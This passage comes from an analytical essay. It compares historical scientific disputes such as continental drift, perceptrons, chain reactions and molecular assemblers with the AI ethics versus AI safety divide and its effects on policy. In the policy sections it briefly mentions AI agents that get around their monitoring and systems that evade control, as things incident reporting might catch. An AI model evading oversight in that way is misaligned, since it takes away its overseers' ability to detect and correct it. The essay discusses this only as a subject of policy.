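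Historians have also blamed a 1926 symposium in New York for turning Americans against Wegener. But *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and that the symposium papers were too weak to justify rejecting it.

Good new evidence for continental drift persuaded few people in the 1950s. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed. The physicist Keith Runcorn found that the directions in European and North American rocks differed consistently, and that the difference disappeared if he assumed the two continents had once been joined. He came to support drift. Most geologists knew too little about the method to appreciate the result, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, and disagreements among the specialists gave everyone else a reason to wait.

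Evidence from the ocean floor finally changed the field. In 1962 the geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and slowly moves outwards on both sides. Other researchers were finding that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge combined the two ideas. They predicted that if the sea floor was spreading, it should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, with the pattern on one side mirroring the other.

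The idea also predicts where the stripes should be. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 3 centimetres a year, rock from that time should now be about 23 kilometres from the ridge on each side. A researcher on a ship can measure this distance and compare it with the dates of volcanic rocks on land.

In November 1966 geologists and geophysicists met privately in New York to compare results. Eos (2016) describes how Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler presented magnetic measurements from a ship that had crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes were symmetrical, went back more than 10 million years, and matched the reversals that other researchers had found by dating lava. Neil Opdyke's team had found the same sequence in mud from the ocean floor. Xavier Le Pichon, who attended, had argued against sea-floor spreading in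 his doctoral thesis earlier that year. He changed his mind after seeing the ship's measurements and became one of the founders of plate tectonics, the theory that explains continental drift by the movement of large plates.

A survey that Pellegrini cites found that 22% of American geologists accepted continental drift before 1961 and about 87% did by 1977. But the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained in 1969 of "biased propaganda" for drift, and in 1972 Paul Wesson listed 74 objections to it. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* notes that some prominent American academics were still unconvinced in the late 1970s.

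Pellegrini doubts that evidence alone changed people's minds. In the survey, recent converts knew as little about the new research as firm opponents did. He gives more weight to a general shift towards seeing nature as changeable, and to supporters of drift getting university posts and teaching the next generation.

But geologists who hadn't read the magnetic studies could still rely on colleagues who had, so the studies may have influenced many people indirectly. A general belief in change had been common since Darwin, so it doesn't explain well why geologists changed their minds in the 1960s. The specialists seem to have changed their minds because the arguments were sound, and most of the others because a consensus had formed.

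Much of the decisive evidence came from people who weren't trying to settle the argument about Wegener's theory of continental drift. The US Navy studied the ocean floor because of its submarines, and governments set up seismographs to detect nuclear tests. According to Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*, Oreskes thinks the Navy delayed discoveries by keeping its data secret. The geologist John Milsom replies that it is "pure fantasy" to think the Navy had good enough data in the mid-1930s to establish plate tectonics. AI companies' unpublished data raise the same problem, because outsiders can't know whether the data would settle a question until they see them.

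### Neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to recognise patterns. The US Navy paid for the work, and the New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected such a machine one day to walk, talk and be conscious. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, proved that there are strict limits on what simple perceptrons can do.

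A light that two switches control is a good example. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a switch is up and 0 if it is down. A single artificial neuron turns the light on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where learning can adjust the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The light must be off when both switches are down, so t can't be negative. It must be on when either switch alone is up, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the light comes on when both switches are up, which is wrong. No amount of training can fix this.

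A network with a second layer can turn the light on when exactly one switch is up. One neuron detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and a third turns the light on only if the first neuron is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do such things, but nobody had a good general method for training them. Minsky and Papert judged that extending their study to networks with more layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuition for other researchers to check, not as a theorem.

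Over the following years, many people came to treat the intuition as part of the proof. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied what he calls the "official history", in which Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and researchers had to abandon them. He argues that this version took hold because symbolic AI had become established and its supporters had gained money and authority. Researchers closer to the subject interpreted the results in more varied ways. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

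In the years after the book, most of the attention and money went away from neural networks, though a few people kept working on them. Symbolic AI also continued, so TripleAmpersand (2020) overstates the effect when it repeats the common view that the book led to a decade and a half without AI research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Backpropagation could train networks with several layers, including ones that solved the two-switch problem.

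Minsky and Papert still defended their conclusions in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. This was partly justified, since neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s and became dominant only after their success at classifying photographs in 2012. Minsky and Papert had also been right that the perceptrons of the 1960s could not do what newspapers promised. But they, and even more so the people who repeated their conclusions, mistook the limits of a simple machine for the limits of a whole approach.

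### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason, because physicists could release energy by firing protons at atoms, but nearly all the protons missed. If a proton released 35 times its own energy when it hit a nucleus, but only one in 100 million hit, the experimenter would get back less than a millionth of the energy put into the protons.

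Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and was irritated by it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and since a neutron has no electric charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it. Szilard reasoned that if a neutron could split an atom that then released two more neutrons, the process would continue without a constant supply of energy.

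Let k be the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If k is 0.9, a single split leads to only about ten in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the number of splits doubles with every generation, and about a kilogram of uranium has split after 80 generations. Nuclear power therefore depended on whether anyone could get k above 1.

Szilard understood the principle but hadn't found the right element, and his early experiments failed. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found signs that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained the result. Within months, several teams had shown that each split released extra neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium where each split caused about 1.0006 more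 on average. The pile produced only half a watt, but it settled whether a chain reaction was possible.

Rutherford had died in 1937, so nobody knows how he would have reacted. Fermi had also been doubtful. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

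A British committee concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and the US Army began acquiring land in Tennessee for uranium factories in the autumn of 1942, before Fermi's pile had run in Chicago. Both governments feared that Germany might build a bomb first. They were right about the physics, but the German programme was much less advanced than they feared.

### Molecular nanotechnology

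In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. He expected them to transform medicine and manufacturing, and warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. In 2003 he compared his theoretical work to early calculations about nuclear chain reactions and to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik.

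His best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that assemblers were physically impossible. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to hold individual atoms. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the available space, and the atoms they picked up would stick to them.

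Drexler replied in an open letter, and the two continued the argument that December in Chemical & Engineering News, where *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their four letters. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, carry out chemical reactions without fingers.

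Smalley replied that the enzymes and ribosomes in that example work in water, so they can't make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler to explain any other chemistry he had in mind. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and that conveyors would bring molecules together in the right position, preventing most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

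Drexler also argued that small machines would be extremely productive. An arm a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, would complete each movement a million times faster. Smalley did not think such an arm could do the chemistry. He replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He said Drexler was living in a "pretend world" where atoms went wherever a computer sent them.

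The disagreement had narrowed by the end. Drexler and Smalley both accepted that fingers holding single atoms wouldn't work, but they still disagreed about how many reactions a machine could perform reliably by positioning molecules. Smalley thought it would be "a very, very short list". An experiment could have tested this by trying particular reactions and counting the errors, but neither man proposed one in the exchange. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to describe a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea was hopeless.

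Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. He could also quote Smalley's own rule that scientists tend to be too optimistic about dates when they call something possible, and are "probably wrong" when they call it impossible. The first half of the rule has proved more accurate in this case. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to end poverty and extend human life, but nobody has yet built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

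Money and politics influenced how the dispute ended. The US government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, and Smalley worried that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. Drexler thought the dangers were a reason to develop the technology faster, and compared failing to develop it to unilateral disarmament. The Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded, said in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* (2003) that Smalley had failed to defend government policy.

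According to The New Atlantis (2004), politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while mainstream researchers had much more modest aims, such as stain-resistant trousers. Scientists and funders increasingly used "nanotechnology" for any work on very small structures, including new materials and coatings, and Drexler started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing". The field could then report steady success without building what Drexler had envisioned, even though his vision had made it famous.

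In 2006 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work, and recommended experiments. No large programme to build assemblers followed, and Smalley had died the year before without changing his mind. The dispute mostly faded without being resolved, partly because people came to mean something different by "nanotechnology". Vallverdú credits the sociologist Wiebe Bijker with the idea that redefining the problem can end a dispute.

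No one has built an assembler, so the optimists' dates were wrong. But very few people have tried to build one, so this doesn't prove that Smalley was right about the chemistry. Protein design, one of the fields Drexler counted as progress towards his goal, has since advanced a great deal. Drexler later worked on AI safety at Oxford.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | How the dispute ended | Decisive evidence | Years taken | Did sceptics change their minds? | Policy in the meantime |
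|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Sound argument among specialists, then wider consensus | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor that matched dated rocks | About 55 (1912 to the late 1960s) | Many did, including Le Pichon; Jeffreys did not | Little depended on the answer |
| Neural networks | A premature consensus, which later results overturned | Proofs about simple networks, then successful training of larger ones | 17 until the revival (1969–1986), 43 until the breakthrough of 2012 | Minsky and Papert were still sceptical in 1988 | Funders favoured symbolic AI |
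| Nuclear energy | Sound argument | A self-sustaining chain reaction | 9 (1933–1942) | Fermi did; Rutherford died too early | Governments started weapons programmes before the demonstration |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Natural death and redefinition | None | About 20 (1986 to the mid-2000s) | Smalley did not | Funders supported other kinds of nanotechnology |

Rutherford, and Minsky and Papert, were right about the methods they had examined. They, or others who extended their conclusions, were wrong to assume that no better method would come along. These cases are a weaker argument than they might seem against people who doubt that current AI methods can lead to AGI, because Smalley also reasoned from the chemistry he knew to machines that nobody had built, and no one has yet shown that he was wrong. His opponents could always answer that a better method would come, and they still do more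 than twenty years later.

Three of these four ideas succeeded, but we can't use that proportion to estimate the odds for AGI, because people like to tell stories about experts who laughed at ideas that turned out to be right. Suppose experts dismiss 100 bold ideas and five turn out to be right. If historians write about four of the five successes but only four of the 95 failures, a reader will think that half of all dismissed ideas succeed, when only 5% did. Including nanotechnology makes the selection a little fairer, but nobody has the complete list of failed ideas needed to calculate the true rate.

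The cases are more useful for showing what kind of evidence leads researchers to agree. Geologists could compare the stripes with dates from other rocks, and physicists could measure whether k was above 1. In both disputes, researchers had made their predictions before seeing the results. Drexler and Smalley never agreed on a measurement like that, and each thought his final letter had exposed the weakness of the other's case.

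Disputes that end because most researchers come to agree deserve more caution. A newcomer to AI in 1975 who asked respected people about neural networks could have heard that Minsky and Papert had settled the matter. She would have had to read their book, *Perceptrons*, closely to learn what they had proved and what they had guessed. The same check is worthwhile today when someone says that "everyone in the field" knows AGI is near, or knows that it is nonsense.

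### What is different about AI

Geologists debating continental drift in 1966 could all look at the same few charts, but anyone can try a chatbot, and people's experiences with AI differ. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case and a programmer whose AI agent finishes a week's work in a morning both have real evidence about what AI can do. Each may trust that experience more than any study, although neither task is typical and next year's model may behave quite differently.

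Companies also have far more to gain or lose from this argument than they did from the one about continents, so saccharin is a closer comparison. Constantin Fahlberg, one of its discoverers, started a business to sell it and carried out his own safety studies in 1886. The sugar industry opposed him, and European governments that earned money from sugar banned his product. They allowed it during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and banned it again in between, as Vallverdú describes. Scientific disputes about saccharin lasted until 2000, more than a century after its discovery. Better toxicology helped settle them, but people on both sides had a financial reason to keep arguing.

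The question also keeps changing, because people define AGI in many ways and revise their definitions as AI improves, whereas physicists knew exactly what would count as a chain reaction. People may therefore settle the argument one capability at a time. In 2026 mathematicians stopped arguing about whether AI could solve major open problems, because it had, but people still disagree about whether AI could run a hospital. "AGI" could also come to mean something more modest, as "nanotechnology" did. A company could announce that it had achieved AGI under such a definition, and journalists could lose interest in the word while the hardest questions about control remained open.

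Geologists could argue about Wegener for half a century because hardly anything depended on the answer. Governments, schools and employers have to decide what to do about AI while the argument is still going on, even if they decide to wait. According to Vallverdú's summary, the sociologist Allan Mazur considers a public controversy closed once policy is settled, whether or not scientists have resolved their part of it. By that definition, the controversy over AI could close in policy long before it closes in research, as the one over the atomic bomb did in 1942, when officials acquired land in Tennessee without knowing whether Fermi's pile would work.

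## What does the divide cost governance?

People in both AI ethics and AI safety complain that their quarrel worsens government decisions about AI by wasting attention, confusing legislators and letting companies play their critics off against each other. Some of this harm is easy to document. Researchers have spent time attacking each other's public statements, and the two communities seldom write papers together.

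It is much harder to show that any government would have passed a better law if the critics had been united. The split was visible in the three best-known policy episodes, but companies' lobbying against regulation and governments' fear of falling behind other countries explain most of what happened.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter also proposed lasting measures, which got less attention: new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify AI-made material, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

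The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of AI's dangers, and its authors objected within days. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes their complaint that "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

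The two lists of demands overlapped a good deal. Both groups wanted synthetic media to be recognisable and companies to be responsible for harm. They disagreed about the pause and the reasons for acting.

No major laboratory paused in response to the pause letter, and a joint letter from both camps would almost certainly have failed too, because each company expected its competitors to carry on. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company. Politicians could also choose the arguments they liked from both sides. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that powerful AI needed special rules, although they found parts of the pause letter alarmist.

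In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute credited its letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. This claim is hard to check because GPT-4 had come out eight days earlier and would have started many such conversations anyway.

Some researchers supported both causes even then. In June 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, published a statement calling on policymakers to use the tools that research on AI's harms had already produced. VentureBeat contrasted its focus on current harms with the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji signed the FAccT statement, but so did the safety researchers Roman Yampolskiy and David Krueger. Krueger had also come up with the idea of a one-sentence statement on extinction.

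### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and focused it on the most advanced models. AI safety researchers had been asking governments to test such models and to treat loss of control as an international problem, and the summit gave them much of what they wanted.

More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and researchers told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. They wanted it to include the workers and communities already affected by AI, and to consider people fired by algorithms or unfairly profiled by the police. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London that week. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

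Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned fairness, bias and privacy but gave much more space to catastrophic harm from advanced models. Britain also announced an institute to test those models. The critics' complaint is fairly convincing here, because a two-day summit has limited seats and hours, and giving half of them to discrimination and work would have left fewer for loss of control.

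But the priorities of Bletchley did not last. In February 2025 France hosted a later summit in the series, called the "AI Action Summit". There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. AI safety researchers had lost much of their influence on the agenda without AI ethics researchers gaining it. Competition with China and hopes of economic growth explain this better than the researchers' disagreement does.

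### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

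The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

AI ethics researchers had no common position on SB 1047. AB 2930, a bill from the same year, was closer to their concerns because it would have required companies to check decision-making software for discrimination. Its author narrowed it to employment, then dropped it at the end of the session without a final vote.

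Both houses passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Many AI ethics researchers would agree with him, but that doesn't show that the split between ethics and safety researchers caused the veto.

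AB 2930 is a reason to doubt that. It regulated the use of AI in important decisions, as Newsom's argument seemed to recommend, and no legislator had to believe in AGI to vote for it, but it failed after business groups lobbied against it. Two bills are too few to prove much, but the most obvious thing they shared was opposition from industry. The disagreement among critics may have made the veto of SB 1047 easier to justify without causing it.

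A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to undergo outside audits. Wiener also left out the liability rules that companies had particularly disliked. Negotiations with companies and advice from an expert panel seem to have produced this compromise. AI ethics and AI safety researchers still had not settled their differences.

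### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The most common accusation against AI safety is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. The editors of *Nature* made it in June 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but the discussion could still take attention away from other subjects.

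Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

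Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. If the accusation is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Clear effect after correction for many tests? |
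|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| How much present harm would matter (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Just short |
| How much present harm would matter (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

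Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more worried about present harms too. The one sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the drop fell just short of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051).

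They then repeated the measurement with more people, and the drop disappeared. A calculation from the published figures shows that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A tiny distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after people read five news items. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

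The experiments can't show what years of such coverage do. They also measured worry, and people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. A reader can become more worried about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but if a legislative committee with 40 hours for AI hearings spends ten on extinction, it has 30 left for other AI issues. But fear of extinction might lead the committee to spend 60 hours on AI, which would leave 50 for the other issues.

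To find out, someone would have to count hearings, bills and agency budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and compare them with those for a similar subject that had no dispute about extinction. The laws of the period give only a rough indication. The EU's AI Act sets rules for hiring and credit software as well as for the largest general models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination in housing and also made developers of very large models report their safety tests. Legislators and officials worked on both problems at once, though one may still have taken attention from the other.

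The two communities rely on mostly different donors for research money, so a dollar for one would often not have gone to the other. They may compete more for government research budgets, but an experiment with news items can't measure that competition.

Talk of extinction could also fail by leaving people unmoved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such talk has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, AI safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about some of the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

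### Acting before the evidence is in

The first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped write, described in January 2025 an "evidence dilemma" facing governments. Rules made early on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden advance in AI, and by then it may be too late to reduce the risk.

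The dilemma is worse if AI capabilities advance quickly. Suppose a government needs three years to recruit and train inspectors for advanced AI. If progress is slow, convincing evidence of danger might appear ten years before the danger itself, so the government could wait for the evidence and still have inspectors ready in time. If progress is fast, the evidence might appear only one year before the danger, and a government that waited for it would have its inspectors ready two years too late.

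California took about 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. In that time, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about sevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 32-fold if it doubles every four. A description of AI that is accurate when legislators start work may therefore be outdated by the time a law is signed.

Stephen Casper, Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding better evidence can become a way to delay, as it did when tobacco companies called for more research. They think early laws should make companies produce and share evidence. Such laws would also be useful to sceptics, because the evidence could show that a feared danger is not appearing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors asked for a rule of this kind when they demanded that companies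 disclose their training data.

However, companies have to pay staff to write up this evidence, which is harder for a small firm than for Google. A regulator with too few experts may never read the reports.

### Which policies need a forecast?

People can support some policies however fast they expect AI to progress. In the table below, "slow" progress means that AI spreads through society over decades, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. "Fast" progress means that AI takes over most AI research within a few years.

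| Policy | If progress is slow | If progress is fast | Must people agree on a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals faulty benefits, hiring and medical software | Gives early warning of systems that evade control | No |
| Outside audits | Catch discrimination and products that don't work | Check for dangerous abilities before release | No, though auditors need to know what to look for |
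| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report false marketing and hidden failures | Lets staff report dangers in models that outsiders have never seen | No |
| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards careful companies | Still useful, but too weak against a catastrophe | Mostly not |
| Compute thresholds | Miss most harmful systems, which are small | Single out the most powerful models, if regulators keep the threshold up to date | Partly |
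| Development pauses | Delay useful products for little benefit | May give researchers and governments time to prepare | Yes |

Liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $200 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most 4%, so the company has too little financial reason to prevent the accident. Legislators who fear such an accident will want rules that apply beforehand, while those who don't may think courts are enough.

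A compute threshold applies extra rules to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. Marta's tenant-screening software would never come near it. Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10^25 in two years, well below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26. Whether to lower the threshold would then depend on how dangerous such a model is, which again raises the disagreement about capabilities.

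A pause requires the most agreement. Someone who expects slow progress sees it only as a delay, and someone who expects fast progress may still oppose it for fear that other countries would continue. Preparing for a pause without starting one requires less agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories didn't want a pause. Someone can support working out how one country could verify that another had stopped training a model without planning for a pause to happen.

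Even the first three policies leave room for dispute. Marta and Tom, from the earlier example, could both support incident reporting and then disagree about what an incident is. Tom wants companies to report every agent that gets around its monitoring, and Marta wants landlords to report every tenant the software wrongly refused. If the regulator can investigate only 500 cases a year, they will argue about priorities again. SB 53's definition of an incident suits Tom much better than Marta.

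### What disagreement is good for

A united movement might have made worse proposals. Mitchell was right that "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, and no inspector could have enforced a ban worded that way. The thresholds in later laws have faults too, but a company can work out whether it has crossed one. If AI ethics researchers had held back their accusation of distraction for the sake of unity, Hoes and Gilardi would not have had it to test.

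Disagreement can also lead researchers to divide up the work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community may learn more if some members pursue ideas that most consider less promising. Suppose ten researchers can find 80 serious faults in welfare software, and ten more would find only another 15. If the second ten study AI agents instead and find 80 serious faults there, the two groups find 160 in total rather than 95.

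But this argument supports different interests, not hostility, since people can divide up work without despising each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that a careful confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, such as those about whose evidence counts and which problems deserve funding. They also warn that personal attacks confuse newcomers and drive away people with mixed or uncertain views. Nobody has counted how many people have left or avoided the field because of such attacks.

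### Joint campaigns in 2025 and 2026

People from both communities have still campaigned on the same side several times. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as much as any state law on catastrophic risk. Civil rights groups, unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety organisations all opposed it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

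The coalition deserves only part of the credit. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors also objected because they did not want to lose their powers. A last-minute compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about children and musicians, withdrew her support. The victory was also incomplete, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

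In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The first signers included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The number of signatures later passed 134,000. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign without giving anything up, since they would expect the ban to prevent nothing. They might still refuse because the statement makes superintelligence sound realistic and could help AI companies advertise.

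*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is broader. Its 33 demands include a ban on superintelligence for now, off-switches, legal liability for developers, labels on AI-generated material, and safety tests for chatbots that might encourage suicide. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, endorsed it, as did the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to start. Teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders and Catherine Bracy's TechEquity also endorsed it. In the campaign's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harm, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe.

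None of the 33 demands mentions discrimination, the subject AI ethics researchers have studied most. A coalition that includes both Bannon and progressive Democrats would find it hard to agree on a demand about it. Broad campaigns can also leave some people worse off, as this one did Marta.

The most surprising alliance came in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author; Émile Torres, who helped to popularise the TESCREAL critique of people like Soares; Gary Marcus; and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organisers also object that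 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

These people could sign together because the accusation is about honesty and power. Soares can sign because he thinks self-improving AI would be deadly, and Torres can sign without expecting self-improving AI to work. Anthropic has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. That answer depends on a forecast, so the signatories would probably disagree about what is wrong with it.

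The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and the critics were as united as they have ever been, but investors still bought Anthropic's shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the company raised over $81 billion, a record for a first sale of shares.

### Can anyone bridge the gap?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two communities can deal with their differences:

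- **Radical confrontation:** each side mainly tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the subject and get on with their technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** both sides attend the same events and sit on the same panels but avoid the hard questions.
- **Critical bridging:** they work together where they can and state openly where they disagree.

The exchange over the pause letter was close to confrontation. Broad statements like the one on Anthropic are closer to coexistence than to bridging, since the signatories don't explain where they differ. The joint article by the *AI 2027* team and their critics and the adversarial collaboration on extinction risk are better examples of bridging, although AI ethics researchers weren't recruited as a group for either.

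Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging the two communities, starting with problems both already study. They looked for such problems in the 3,550 papers they compared, sorting the risks into 60 detailed categories for AI ethics and 56 for AI safety. One example is how an AI system handles people or situations unlike those in its training data. Safety researchers ask whether it still works, and ethics researchers whether it still treats people fairly. A hospital that tests a diagnostic model on patients from another region could answer both questions with the same data. Both communities also study how to find out what people value. Ethics researchers often ask different groups of people, while safety researchers often try to infer values from behaviour.

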